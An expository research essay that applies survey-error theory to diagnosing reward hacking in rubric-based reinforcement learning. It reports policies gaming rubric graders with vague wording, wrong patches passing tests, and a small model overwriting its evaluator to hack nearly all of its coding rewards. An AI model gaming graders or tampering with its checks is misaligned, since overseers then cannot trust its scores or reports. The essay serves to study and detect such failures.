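# Attributing Reward Hacking to the Rubric, the Grader or the Processing of Scores

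## How a rubric-based reward is produced, and how surveys classify their errors

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward stands in for something the designers care about but cannot measure directly, such as whether medical advice is good. Reward hacking occurs when the reward keeps rising while the quality it stands for stalls or falls.

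Developers who discover reward hacking still have to find its source. Many rewards are now produced in several steps. Someone writes a list of requirements, a second model checks each answer against the list, and a formula combines the results into one number. A fault at any step can distort training, and each fault needs a different repair. Similarly, a published unemployment rate can be wrong because of the question, the interviewer or the data entry. Since the 1940s, survey statisticians have developed a classification of such errors, known as total survey error. Whether this classification helps with rewards depends on the details of both procedures.

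### From a prompt to an update

When a computer can check an answer, as with a sum or a program that must pass tests, the reward is one for a right answer and zero for a wrong one. Other questions, such as one about a feverish child, have no answer key. For these, rubric-based reinforcement learning uses a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria, and a grader, usually another language model, which decides whether a response meets each criterion. Papers also call the grader a verifier or a judge. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave every prompt its own rubric and had the grader answer yes or no on each criterion.

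Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI worked this way in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. The policy, meaning the model in training, received only the prompt and wrote 16 responses to it. The grader received the prompt, the response and the rubric. A sample of 500 prompts had 12,956 criteria, about 26 per prompt. For each criterion, the grader returned a short explanation and a verdict of true or false. Its instructions were to count a criterion with several parts as met only if every part was met, but not to require every example that followed a phrase like "such as".

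An invented case makes the arithmetic easier to follow. A parent asks how to treat a child's fever at home, and the rubric has three criteria. The response should tell the parent to get medical help at once if the child is under three months old (weight 5), give a paracetamol dose that suits the child's age (weight 3), and advise plenty of fluids (weight 2). Write $w_k$ for the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ for the verdict, 1 if the grader finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. Mahmoud and colleagues score a response as

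$$R = \frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{k:\,w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

The first sum gives credit for the things a response should contain. The second covers criteria with negative weights, which describe faults, and gives credit for avoiding them. Dividing by the total weight keeps the score between 0 and 1. For a response with the warning and the fluids but no dose:

$$
\begin{aligned}
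\text{weights} &= (5,\,3,\,2), \text{ total } 10\\
\text{verdicts} &= (1,\,0,\,1)\\
R &= (5\cdot 1 + 3\cdot 0 + 2\cdot 1)/10 = 0.7
\end{aligned}
$$

Aggregation is the rule that turns verdicts into a score. A weighted sum of this sort was still the default in late 2026, according to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026). Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the grader the whole rubric and asking for a single number, which they call implicit aggregation.

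Weighted sums are attractive because they give partial credit. An answer key allows two reward levels, whereas three yes-or-no criteria allow up to eight. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) argues that the extra levels matter most early in training, when nearly every response is imperfect and the algorithm needs to rank bad responses above worse ones. The fever rubric allows only seven levels, because its two smaller weights add up to the largest (3 + 2 = 5). A response with only the emergency warning therefore scores 0.5, the same as one with the dose and the fluids but no warning. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this property compensation, meaning that a response can miss a critical criterion and make up the lost reward on easier ones.

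Negative weights require a further choice of formula. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes as standard a formula that subtracts penalties, divides by the sum of the positive weights alone and clips the result to between 0 and 1. If the fever rubric gains a fourth criterion, "recommends aspirin", with weight −5, the response above, which does not mention aspirin, scores 12/15 = 0.8 under the first formula and 7/10 = 0.7 under the second. An empty response scores 0.33 under the first, for recommending no aspirin, and 0 under the second. The 0.33 is mostly harmless because of how the scores are processed next.

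Mahmoud and colleagues, like most of this literature, train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that compares the responses to one prompt with one another. It converts each score into an advantage, which Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, write as

$$\hat{A}_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(\mathbf{R})}{\text{std}(\mathbf{R})}$$

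where $\mathbf{R}$ holds the scores of all the responses in the group. Take a group of four, scored on the original three criteria:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbf{R} &= (0.7,\; 0.5,\; 0.5,\; 0.3)\\
\text{mean} &= 0.5, \quad \text{std} \approx 0.14\\
\hat{\mathbf{A}} &\approx (+1.41,\; 0,\; 0,\; -1.41)
\end{aligned}
$$

The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. GRPO also limits the size of each step and penalises the policy for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself.

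This step preserves only the relative differences between scores in the group. Adding 0.33 to all four scores, or halving them all, leaves the advantages unchanged. For any one prompt, the two treatments of penalties give scores that are shifted and rescaled versions of each other, so they push the policy in the same direction except where clipping applies. For the same reason, a grader that overscores every response to a prompt by the same amount does no damage.

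An error on a single response, however, can distort the advantages of the whole group. Suppose the fourth response contains only the dose, and the grader wrongly finds the emergency warning in it. Its score rises from 0.3 to 0.8 and its advantage from −1.41 to about +1.35, so training reinforces the worst response in the group most. The advantages of the two middle responses drop from 0 to about −0.96, although the grader's verdicts on them have not changed. One error does much less harm with 26 criteria, and *Rubric-Grounded RL* shows that independent errors average out as the number of equally weighted criteria grows. That result does not apply to errors that a policy can learn to provoke, because those errors are not independent.

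### Why a rising reward proves little

The proxy reward is the number that training maximises. The intended quality is what the designers want from the responses, and nobody observes it directly. Reward hacking is a rise in the proxy reward without a matching rise in intended quality, but the training curve shows only the proxy reward.

Suppose the average score on fever questions rises from 0.5 to 0.7. The policy may have learned to include the emergency warning, or to write vague sentences about babies and doctors that the grader mistakes for the warning. Or it may actually meet every criterion while adding false claims that no criterion covers. The curve looks the same in all three cases, and in practice they occur together. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that as the proxy reward rises, real improvement continues while exploitation of the grader's mistakes grows.

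In all four of their main runs, the training grader's reward peaked at or next to the final checkpoint, the last saved copy of the policy. In the two runs with the weaker grader, however, scores from a panel of three stronger models peaked in the middle of training. A developer watching only the training reward would have had no reason to stop then.

### Total survey error

Surveys also use a number produced by a procedure in place of a quantity that nobody can fully observe. Maslovskaya's *Data Quality*, a lecture for Britain's National Centre for Research Methods, defines total survey error as the difference between a population figure, such as a mean or a total, and the survey's estimate of it.

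Survey statistics began with sampling error, the part of that difference that mathematics handles best. Jerzy Neyman published the basic theory of sampling from 1934 onward, and *The Roots and Evolution of the Total Survey Error Concept* (Lyberg and Stukel) calls it the first building block of survey methodology. *Measurement Error in Survey Operations Management* (Edwards, Maitland and Connor) reports that every serious survey needed a figure for sampling error by the late 1930s. By mid-century, statisticians were also noting the many errors unrelated to sampling. *Introducing the Total Survey Error framework* (Pennay, 2014) dates the idea of total error to 1944, but it spread slowly. Most survey textbooks of the 1950s were still about sampling, and Edwards and colleagues credit Robert Groves's 1989 work with drawing attention to the various sources of error.

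A statistical office might interview 2,000 people in the labour force to estimate the unemployment rate. If the true rate is 5%, chance alone will move the estimate by about half a percentage point from one simple random sample to the next. This variation is called sampling error, and the office can compute its size from its own data.

Specification error arises when a question measures a different concept from the one the office intended. Suppose the office wants to count people who have no job and are looking for one. If it asks "Are you unemployed?", some retired people may hear the question correctly and truthfully say yes, which would make the estimate too high.

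Frame error comes from the list the office samples from. Pennay describes a 2011 Australian survey that added mobile numbers because about one adult in five lived in a household without a landline. A landline-only survey would miss these people, and if unemployment is higher among them, its unemployment estimate will be too low.

Some people on the list do not respond, or skip a question, which causes nonresponse error if they differ from those who answer. A low response rate does not prove that they differ. Pennay cites the Pew Research Center, whose typical telephone survey response rate fell from 36% in 1997 to 9% in 2012. Pew still found that properly weighted surveys were accurate on most political, social and economic measures.

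Measurement error is the difference between a person's answer and the true answer to the question as worded. It can arise when an unemployed respondent is embarrassed and says he has a job, when an interviewer rewords the question, or when a form that works on paper confuses people on a phone. The recording of Maslovskaya's lecture includes the example of a respondent who reports four trips abroad in the past year but forgets a day trip to Amsterdam, so the true value is five.

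The office then turns the answers into data, and mistakes at this stage are called processing errors. For example, a clerk might code "between contracts" as employed, or a program might assign the wrong weight to a region.

The borders between these categories are not entirely firm. Maslovskaya's slides list mistakes in survey weights under processing error and errors in weight adjustment under modelling. They also describe processing error as contributing to measurement error. Pennay puts weighting under a separate heading, adjustment error, and adds inferential error, which occurs when analysts draw the wrong conclusion from sound data. Smith (2011), in *Refining the Total Survey Error Perspective*, objects to the loose use of "error". Smith would either keep the term for cases where a measured value differs from a true one or rename the framework "total survey measurement variation". The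 objection has some force, because different answers to two wordings of a question show that responses vary, but showing which wording is at fault requires a true value.

### Bias, variance and the sum

Errors from every source take two forms, bias and variance. Salganik's *Bit by Bit* explains them by imagining the same survey repeated 1,000 times. Bias is the difference between the average of the 1,000 estimates and the true value, and variance is how widely the estimates spread around their average. Respondents who are too embarrassed to say they are jobless create bias, because they all push the estimate in the same direction, and more interviews will not correct it. Careless mistakes in both directions mostly create variance.

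The usual summary is the mean squared error. Maslovskaya gives it as the total bias squared plus the variance components from all the sources. With $B_s$ for the bias from source $s$ and $V_s$ for its variance, that is

$$\text{MSE} = \Big(\sum_s B_s\Big)^2 + \sum_s V_s$$

where the biases come from specification, frame, nonresponse, measurement and processing, and the variances from those sources and from sampling. The formula assumes that the random errors from different sources are unrelated. The version that Groves and Lyberg give in their 2010 review of the field has an extra term for the covariance between sampling and response errors.

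Mean squared error adds the biases together before squaring them, which makes it hard to apportion blame. Suppose a badly worded question pushes the unemployment estimate up by 1 point, embarrassment pushes it down by 1.5, and the sampling variance is 0.25. The total bias is −0.5, and the mean squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If the office then trains its interviewers so well that respondents hide nothing, the bias becomes +1 and the mean squared error rises to 1.25. Fixing one problem has made the estimate worse because the two biases had been partly cancelling each other. There is also no natural way to say what share of the original 0.5 came from the wording, because squaring the total bias produces a term that depends on the product of the two biases.

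Efforts to reduce one error can also increase another. Pennay reports a German panel study of people on income benefits, in which additional telephone calls kept bringing the estimate closer to the truth, even among people who took 15 or more calls to reach. The researchers then switched the remaining cases to face-to-face interviews and went back to people who had refused. Response rates rose again, but nonresponse error did not shrink any further, and measurement error grew. Groves and Lyberg note that people who are reluctant to take part tend to give less accurate answers once they do. The trade is sometimes worthwhile, as in the Australian survey, where the gain in coverage from mobile phones more than made up for slightly worse answers.

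### What surveys seldom measure

Groves and Lyberg (2010), who are proponents of the framework, concede in *Total Survey Error* that estimating the components places large burdens on a survey's design and that most surveys do not attempt it. They also admit that the framework omits non-statistical qualities, of which Pennay's examples include timeliness and credibility. Pennay's summary of their list adds that survey researchers still attend mainly to sampling error and that the framework has not become their dominant paradigm. Yet Groves and Lyberg call it the "central organizing structure" of survey methodology. Both are probably true, since a framework can organise how methodologists think without changing what most surveys report. In the United States, the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology, in *Measuring and Reporting Sources of Error in Surveys* (2001), examined how federal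 agencies reported their errors and found the reporting worse than it had expected.

Most survey errors are hard to measure in practice because an ordinary probability sample provides an estimate of its own sampling variance and very little else. To measure how much a person's answers vary, the office must interview some people twice. To measure the interviewers' effect, it must assign respondents to interviewers at random, so that differences between interviewers' results reflect the interviewers themselves. To measure bias, it needs something close to the true value, such as an administrative record for the same person. Pennay notes that computing the mean squared error requires an unbiased estimate of the quantity being surveyed, which would make the survey largely unnecessary.

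So Groves and Lyberg place the framework's lasting value at the design stage, where it helps planners balance costs against likely errors. Edwards and colleagues observe that attempts to quantify every kind of nonsampling error in one survey have been relatively rare. Even the ambitious ones leave gaps. *Total Survey Error Assessment for Sociodemographic Subgroups*, by Wolter, Pineau and colleagues, assessed coverage, nonresponse and measurement error in the 2012 US National Immunization Survey, but not specification error. The federal committee's five headings also omit it. Researchers can use re-interviews and better records to check whether people answered a question correctly, but not whether it was the right question to ask.

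## Specification, grader and processing error defined for rewards

Three of the survey categories carry over to a rubric-based reward. The rubric corresponds to the question, the grader's verdicts to the recorded answers, and the scoring program to the survey's data processing. Specification, grader and processing error can be defined so that they add up exactly to the gap between the proxy reward and the intended quality.

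### Three differences that add up to the gap

For one response, write $Q$ for its intended quality, $g$ for the verdicts the grader gave, and $g^*$ for the verdicts that a correct application of the criteria would give. Write $f$ for what the training program actually does with verdicts, including aggregation, and $f^*$ for what the designers want it to do. The proxy reward is $R = f(g)$, and

$$R - Q = \underbrace{f^*(g^*) - Q}_{\text{specification}} \;+\; \underbrace{f^*(g) - f^*(g^*)}_{\text{grader}} \;+\; \underbrace{f(g) - f^*(g)}_{\text{processing}}$$

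The equation always holds because $f^*(g^*)$ and $f^*(g)$ are each added once and subtracted once. It only defines terms, so no experiment could confirm or refute it.

The fever rubric has weights of 5 for the emergency warning, 3 for the dose and 2 for fluids. An invented response gives the right dose, advises fluids and mentions babies and doctors too vaguely to count as the warning. It also falsely claims that antibiotics bring fevers down, which no criterion covers. The correct verdicts are (0, 1, 1), for a weighted score of 0.5. The grader wrongly counts the vague mention as the warning and returns (1, 1, 1), so the reward is 1.0. If doctors would rate the response 0.3, the reward is 0.7 too high, with 0.2 from specification error (0.5 − 0.3) and 0.5 from grader error (1.0 − 0.5).

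Suppose the program has a bug that makes it stop reading at the first "false" and count every later criterion as unmet. The bug has no effect on this response, since the grader never returned "false". But if a developer measured processing error before grader error, by feeding the correct verdicts through the real program, the score would be 0 instead of 0.5. The processing error would then be −0.5 and the grader error would rise to 1.0, so the two would still sum to 0.5.

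The split also depends on what counts as ideal. If the designers think a response without the emergency warning deserves no credit, then $f^*$ maps the correct verdicts to 0, and the specification error becomes negative.

| Step measured first, after specification | Ideal rule | Specification | Grader | Processing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader | Weighted sum | +0.2 | +0.5 | 0 | +0.7 |
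| Processing | Weighted sum | +0.2 | +1.0 | −0.5 | +0.7 |
| Grader | No credit without the warning | −0.3 | +1.0 | 0 | +0.7 |

All of these rows are correct. The order matters because the bug's effect depends on the verdicts it receives, just as the badly worded unemployment question mattered more once interviewers had removed the embarrassment. A perfect grader would not remove the gap here either, because with the bug still in place the reward would fall from 1.0 to 0, which is 0.3 too low.

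A workable convention keeps the order in the equation and uses the designers' stated rule as the ideal, or a weighted sum if they have not stated one. An alternative is to average over the possible orders, but this requires swap tests for every combination of components, each changing one component while holding the others fixed.

### Differences between responses

A published unemployment rate has to be right in level, but GRPO uses only the differences between responses to one prompt. For two such responses, $i$ and $j$, subtracting one equation from the other gives

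$$(R_i - R_j) - (Q_i - Q_j) = \Delta_{\text{specification}} + \Delta_{\text{grader}} + \Delta_{\text{processing}}$$

where each $\Delta$ is the error on response $i$ minus the error on response $j$. An error that is the same on both drops out. The fever rubric's silence about false claims therefore does no harm while no response makes any, or while all make equally bad ones. It starts to matter when some responses make them and others do not, which can happen partway through training with the rubric unchanged.

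For yes-or-no rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, put this in terms of error rates. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong answers that receive credit and $\rho^-$ the share of right answers that do not. If $r^*$ is the reward the designers intend and $\tilde r$ the one the grader gives, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\, r^*$$

If a grader accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 15% of right ones, a right answer receives an average reward of 0.85 and a wrong one 0.10. Subtracting the group mean removes the constant 0.10, which leaves 0.75 of the true difference between right and wrong. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which changes this factor. The calculation assumes that errors depend only on whether the answer is right. It fails for errors that a policy can learn to provoke, such as credit for any response with a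 certain opening phrase.

The three-part equation requires $Q$ to be on the same scale as $R$. If doctors rate responses from 1 to 7, someone has to decide what reward a 4 corresponds to. Changing that conversion changes only the specification error, since $Q$ doesn't appear in the other two terms. The size of a specification error is therefore less firmly determined than the size of a grader error, even when the doctors' judgement is excellent.

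### Rules for hard cases

Most disputes about classification can be settled by imagining that the checker follows its written instructions perfectly. Any error that remains is specification error.

A badly chosen criterion weight is a specification error, because the weight sets how much a requirement matters, which is part of what the designers mean by quality. Maslovskaya classes mistakes in survey weights as processing errors, but those weights correct the make-up of a sample. For rewards, it is a processing error if the program reads a 3 as a 5, or if it uses a formula that lets fluids and dose make up for a missing warning against the designers' wishes. The distinction is slight, since a big enough weight has nearly the same effect as a different formula. For example, if the emergency warning had a weight of 50, a response without it could score at most 5/55, or about 0.09.

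Ambiguous wording is harder to classify. Kasprzyk's *Measurement error in household surveys*, a chapter of a United Nations handbook, gives the example of asking people how many jobs they have without saying whether temporary or part-time ones count. Kasprzyk treats this as measurement error, with the questionnaire as one of four sources alongside the interviewer, the respondent and the mode of data collection. For rewards, it is more useful to count ambiguity as a specification error, because even a better grader cannot determine which reading the designers had in mind. Smith makes a similar distinction between an error and a difference in true values, which applies here because each reading of a criterion has its own correct verdict.

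The analyst can choose the fair reading of the rubric that fits most of the grader's verdicts and apply it to every response. Verdicts that depart from this reading are grader errors, even if they fit another fair reading. Any difference between the chosen reading and what the designers meant is specification error.

A wrong answer key is also a specification error. If the key gives 12 where the right answer is 13, a checker that rejects 13 has made the comparison correctly. Gupta and Joshi, who survey 58 studies of faulty verifiers, report wrong references for 11% of the solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and for about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of judgements on steps in mathematical solutions. They also describe a study that built a set of wrong labels from a model's wrong answers, 16.4% of which turned out to be correct. Some of the original keys were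 incomplete, which is specification error, and some of the equivalence checks had failed, which is grader error, so the figure cannot be assigned to either alone.

These definitions depart furthest from common usage when a test suite is incomplete. When a wrong program passes all its tests and the computer ran every test correctly, papers usually call this a verifier error. Under the rule above it is a specification error, and the repair is to write more tests. Gupta and Joshi report that an automated attacker found a patch already known to be wrong that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs.

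Formal proofs are an even clearer case. Lean's kernel, the part that checks each step, certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it doesn't check whether that statement captures the intended problem. An audit of five benchmarks that Gupta and Joshi cite produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them mechanically proven. The findings ranged from vacuous statements, which inflate scores, to unprovable ones, which deflate them, and improving the kernel would fix neither.

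A checker that compares text character by character will reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2". This is a grader error, because recognising equal answers is the grader's job. Unlike the test suite, which was written for one particular problem, the comparison code is used for every problem. As a rough guide, material written for one prompt (its rubric, key, tests or formal statement) belongs to specification, and shared components belong to the grader or to processing. This guide doesn't work when one rubric is used for every prompt.

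Losing the answer while extracting it from the response is a processing error, even though extraction happens before grading. Here $g$ is the verdict the grader would have given on the properly extracted answer. Implicit aggregation produces no separate verdicts to inspect, so grader error and processing error cannot be distinguished.

### What the three parts omit

*Bit by Bit* divides total survey error into errors of representation, which concern who ends up in the data, and errors of measurement. Specification, grader and processing error are all errors of measurement, because they concern the scores that responses receive on a given set of training prompts.

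The choice of prompts can do as much damage as a bad rubric. If a set of medical prompts hardly mentions newborns, the policy may get worse at questions about them while earning full reward on every training prompt. This corresponds to coverage error. Sampling error has a counterpart too, since the 16 responses that a policy writes to a prompt are a small sample of those it could have written.

A prompt whose responses all get the same reward is roughly equivalent to nonresponse in a survey, because the advantages are all zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. Gupta and Joshi note that such groups of responses are common even with a correct verifier. *Total Survey Error in Practice* (Biemer, de Leeuw and colleagues, 2017) points out that efforts to extend a survey's coverage can increase nonresponse. Adding very hard prompts to a training set should have a similar effect,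 because a prompt contributes nothing to the update if the policy fails all 16 attempts at it.

### Survey designs and their counterparts

Survey researchers have several standard designs for isolating one source of error, and each has a plausible counterpart for rewards. Kasprzyk describes every design in the table except the multitrait-multimethod design, in which researchers measure several characteristics, each by several methods, to see whether the results depend on the characteristic or the method.

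| Survey design | Procedure | Counterpart for a reward | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record check | Compare answers with outside records | Compare verdicts with those of a stronger reference | Errors in the reference |
| Reinterview | Repeat the same interview with the same people | Run the same grader again on the same responses | Mistakes the grader repeats |
| Random assignment of interviewers | Give each interviewer a random part of the sample | Give each grader a random part of the responses, or all of them | Mistakes all the graders share |
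| Split-ballot wording | Give random groups different wordings | Grade the same responses under two wordings of a criterion | Which wording is closer to the intention |
| Multitrait-multimethod | Measure several traits by several methods | Judge several criteria with several graders or instruction formats | Errors common to all the methods |

The errors a record check can detect depend on who is sampled. In a North Carolina study that Kasprzyk cites, researchers asked people known to have been in motor vehicle accidents about those accidents. Respondents failed to report only 3.4% of accidents from the previous three months, but over 27% of those from nine to twelve months before. Because everyone in the sample had had an accident, the study could not detect people who reported one that never happened.

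Audits of graders have the same limitation. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 responses that answer checkers had rejected, which found that 38.5% were correct. The audit covered only rejected responses, so it could not detect wrong answers that the checkers had accepted. For the same reason, 38.5% is not the false-negative rate, which is the share of all correct responses that were rejected.

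Record checks assume that the records are complete and accurate and that researchers have matched them to the right people. Kasprzyk calls these assumptions unrealistic. The matching problem does not arise for rewards, because the reference judgment is made on the same response, but the reference can still be faulty.

A plain reinterview measures inconsistency. For yes-or-no questions, half the share of answers that change estimates what survey researchers call simple response variance. If a grader reverses 8% of its verdicts on a second run, the estimate is 0.04. A grader that made the same mistakes both times would score 0, the best possible result.

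To measure bias instead, survey offices send their best interviewers to repeat the interview and resolve any differences between the answers with the respondent. Even so, Kasprzyk reports a study of the US Current Population Survey in which the reconciled reinterview missed up to half of the original errors. Checking one grader with another can also miss errors if both tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier judges together provide only about as much information as two independent votes.

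Repeated measurement is much easier with rewards than with surveys. Survey respondents remember an earlier interview and may be tired of it, so researchers usually divide them among interviewers and compare averages. A developer can submit the same response to twenty graders, or to one grader under twenty wordings, and compare the verdicts case by case. Designs that Kasprzyk describes as expensive and often difficult therefore become fairly cheap, except for obtaining a trustworthy reference.

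### Other ways to classify the errors

Gupta and Joshi classify errors by where they enter training. The four entry points are wrong or incomplete reference labels; answer extraction and the verifier's configuration; the checker, test suite or judge itself; and access that lets the policy alter the verifier or its environment. The list is useful to engineers because each point is a part of the system that they can inspect.

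Its weakness is that it groups an incomplete test suite with a careless judge, although the first needs more tests and the second needs a better model. For rubrics, Gupta and Joshi argue that researchers must separate verifier error from specification error, because a better judge fixes only verifier error. They list this separation as an open problem.

Their scheme handles tampering better. Suppose a policy with access to the test files rewrites them so that every program passes. The three-part equation would count the excess as grader or processing error. But the developer has to remove the policy's access, because a stronger grader or a new formula would not help. In one study they cite, Phi-4-mini, a small model that could overwrite its evaluator, ended up hacking at a rate of 99.9% while actually solving 1.2% of its coding problems.

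In *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure directly how much error came from ambiguity in the task and how much was specific to the model. They had language models label educational texts on ordered scales, such as four levels of grammaticality. They also separated boundary errors, which are one level off, from conceptual errors, which are two or more levels off.

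To estimate the task's share, two education graduate students labelled a sample using the same instructions as the model. If the students' rate of a given type of error is $h$ and the model's is $m$, the task-driven part of the model's error is

$$T = \frac{h}{h+m}\cdot m$$

and the remainder is model-specific. Moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 cut the model-specific errors, while the task-driven part changed by less than 1% on each of four tasks. Xu and colleagues take this as support for their split.

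The formula would produce much of that stability anyway. Suppose the students err on 10% of items and the model's error rate falls from 40% to 30%. $T$ then falls only from 8% to 7.5%, whatever the reason for the model's improvement. If the model made no errors, $T$ would be zero, even though it is meant to measure ambiguity that no model can remove. If the model erred as often as the students, the formula would attribute half of the model's errors to the task and half to the model.

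Giving careful people the grader's instructions is still a good idea. If they make the same mistakes as the grader, the wording is a plausible cause, and the rule for ambiguous criteria assigns those cases to specification error. But Xu and colleagues compare every label with a ground truth built for the same coding scheme, so a scheme that clearly and consistently measured the wrong thing would produce no error of either kind. The boundary and conceptual error types also don't apply to yes-or-no verdicts, which cannot be two levels off.

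### Respondents who learn the questionnaire

The main objection to borrowing survey methods is that they may be wrong for a reward if they assume that what they measure does not change in response to being measured. Training pushes a policy towards whatever raises its reward, including the grader's mistakes, whereas people who answer a labour force survey are not trying to move the unemployment rate.

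Survey researchers use the term "motivated misreporting" for a mild version of the problem, in which respondents give false answers to get through an interview faster. The usual setting is the filter question, which decides whether further questions apply. *Misreporting Among Reluctant Respondents* (Bach, Eckman and Daikeler, 2020) illustrates it with questions about jobs. In the interleafed format, the interviewer asks whether the respondent has ever held a full-time job and, after a yes, immediately asks for the dates, the weekly hours and the industry. The interviewer then asks the filter question about part-time jobs, which has its own follow-ups. By the third filter, a respondent can tell that "no" saves time. In the grouped format, all the filter questions come before any follow-ups, so the respondent can't learn this while answering them.

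Respondents say yes less often in the interleafed format. They may be lying, or the grouped format may encourage people to agree with everything. *Assessing the Mechanisms of Misreporting to Filter Questions in Surveys* (Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues, 2014) tested both explanations by linking answers from a German telephone survey to administrative data. The survey had 18 filter questions, each of which could trigger four follow-ups. The records strongly supported deliberate underreporting, although it did not always occur, and gave less support to the tendency to agree.

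The same behaviour can also cause more than one type of error. Tourangeau, Kreuter and Eckman (2015) note in *Motivated misreporting* that when a survey uses screening questions to find eligible people, false answers keep some of them out of the sample. Respondents have the same motive as with filter questions, but the result is coverage error rather than measurement error. Interviewers also seem to contribute.

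So respondents do learn to exploit a questionnaire, but they seem to do so only to a limited extent. *Motivated Misreporting*, Eckman's overview of this research, describes an analysis of more than 10,000 people who took part in four waves of the US Consumer Expenditure Survey. The analysis found no decline in the quality of their answers, which if anything improved. Bach and colleagues expected the people who were hardest to recruit to misreport more, but found only limited evidence of this in data from the Netherlands, the United States and Germany.

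A policy has far more opportunity to cheat than a respondent, who sees one or two dozen filter questions and gains a few minutes by cheating. One pass through the medical prompts that Mahmoud and colleagues used produces about 200,000 scored responses, and every update carries over to the next batch. The objection is therefore right about the scale of the problem, and it has two consequences for the three-part split.

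A survey office can reinterview 5% of its sample and apply the resulting error rate to the rest, but a grader's error rate on responses from the start of training may not hold at the end, because the policy has since moved towards responses that score well. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring false positives and false negatives on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. The equation remains valid at every checkpoint, but its three terms need new estimates each time.

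The equation also cannot predict the effect of training with a better grader, because it divides the gap on existing responses, which came from training on the faulty reward. With a better grader, the policy would have learned to write different responses, perhaps exploiting weaknesses in the rubric that had not been worth exploiting before. A grader error of 0.5 at the final checkpoint therefore does not mean that training with a perfect grader would have closed the gap by 0.5. Measuring that effect requires a new training run.

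The survey remedy does not work for training a policy either. Grouping the filter questions works because respondents do not see the consequences of any answer until they have answered all the questions. A policy learns only from the consequences of its answers, so hiding them would stop the training.

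## Choosing a reference and showing that reward and quality have parted

Before dividing the gap between reward and quality among its possible causes, researchers have to show that the gap exists and is growing. This requires a reference, a second source of judgement that training never optimises against. Every later test uses the same reference, so its mistakes affect all of the results.

### What each kind of reference can reveal

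A reference can estimate either of two unknowns in the three-part equation. If it applies the same rubric as the grader, it estimates the correct verdicts $g^*$ and so measures grader error. If it judges the response as a whole, it estimates the intended quality $Q$, and the measured gap mixes all three kinds of error.

Human experts can do both jobs, but they are too expensive to use throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues evaluated a checkpoint every 25 training steps on 300 prompts, which at 26 criteria per prompt comes to about 7,800 verdicts per checkpoint. Experts therefore usually check only a sample of the reference's verdicts.

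Stronger models are the common substitute. They are too expensive to use for grading every response in training, but grading a few hundred now and then is affordable. In *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the reference model cost 20 times as much per token as the training grader.

Another option is to hold some criteria back from training, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* does with criteria written by physicians. If one judge applies both sets of criteria to the same responses, a difference in trend between the two scores comes from the content of the criteria. The held-out set also has omissions.

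Judges can also compare two responses without a rubric. This can expose faults that nobody thought to write down, but each judge applies its own unstated standards. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used two models from different families as judges to compare the untrained model's answers with the trained policy's. On medical questions, both usually preferred the untrained model's answers. On science questions, one preferred them in about 1% of pairs and the other in about 90%, so a developer who had used only one judge would have been confident in a conclusion that the other contradicted.

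Exact checks avoid most of these problems, but they are available mainly in mathematics, logic and code. They can also show that a faulty reward did little harm. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which incomplete unit tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, while accuracy on held-out programming problems changed by only 0.2.

### Scoring the policy's own outputs, more than once

A single comparison between reward and reference proves little, because a strict reference gives lower scores to everything. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on medical rubrics. Every 20 steps, the training grader and a stronger judge from another company scored the same responses to 1,000 prompts from HealthBench-Hard, the difficult part of a set of health conversations with physician-written rubrics. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 points to 44, and the first 29 points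 might only reflect the stronger judge's strictness.

The better evidence is that the curves moved in opposite directions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training grader's score kept rising to 72%. As Yang and colleagues argue, a fixed bias in a judge shifts its whole curve up or down but cannot make it fall while the other rises. They concede that a bias that changes with the policy could. For example, if responses grow longer during training and the stronger judge penalizes length, its score will fall even if the longer answers are just as good.

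An outside benchmark is a useful second check, although it changes the prompts, criteria and grader at once. Mahmoud and colleagues scored their medical checkpoints on 1,000 examples from HealthBench. The policy trained with the weaker grader peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger grader reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that. The check is fairly independent because physicians wrote the HealthBench rubrics, but the model that applies them, GPT-4.1, is from OpenAI, as are both training graders.

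The checkpoints are needed because a grader can agree well with the reference on a fixed set of responses and still produce policies that hack the reward. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate a larger "gold" judge, measured how well each agreed with it on 738 fixed examples, and then used the small judges to train policies. Two versions of one small judge had almost the same agreement, 85.9 and 85.1 on a scale where 100 is perfect. Policies trained with the first kept gaining in the gold judge's scores, but policies trained with the second clearly hacked the reward. A larger judge that gave scores without first reasoning had higher agreement than either, at 87.8, but policies trained with it were also hacking by the end of training.

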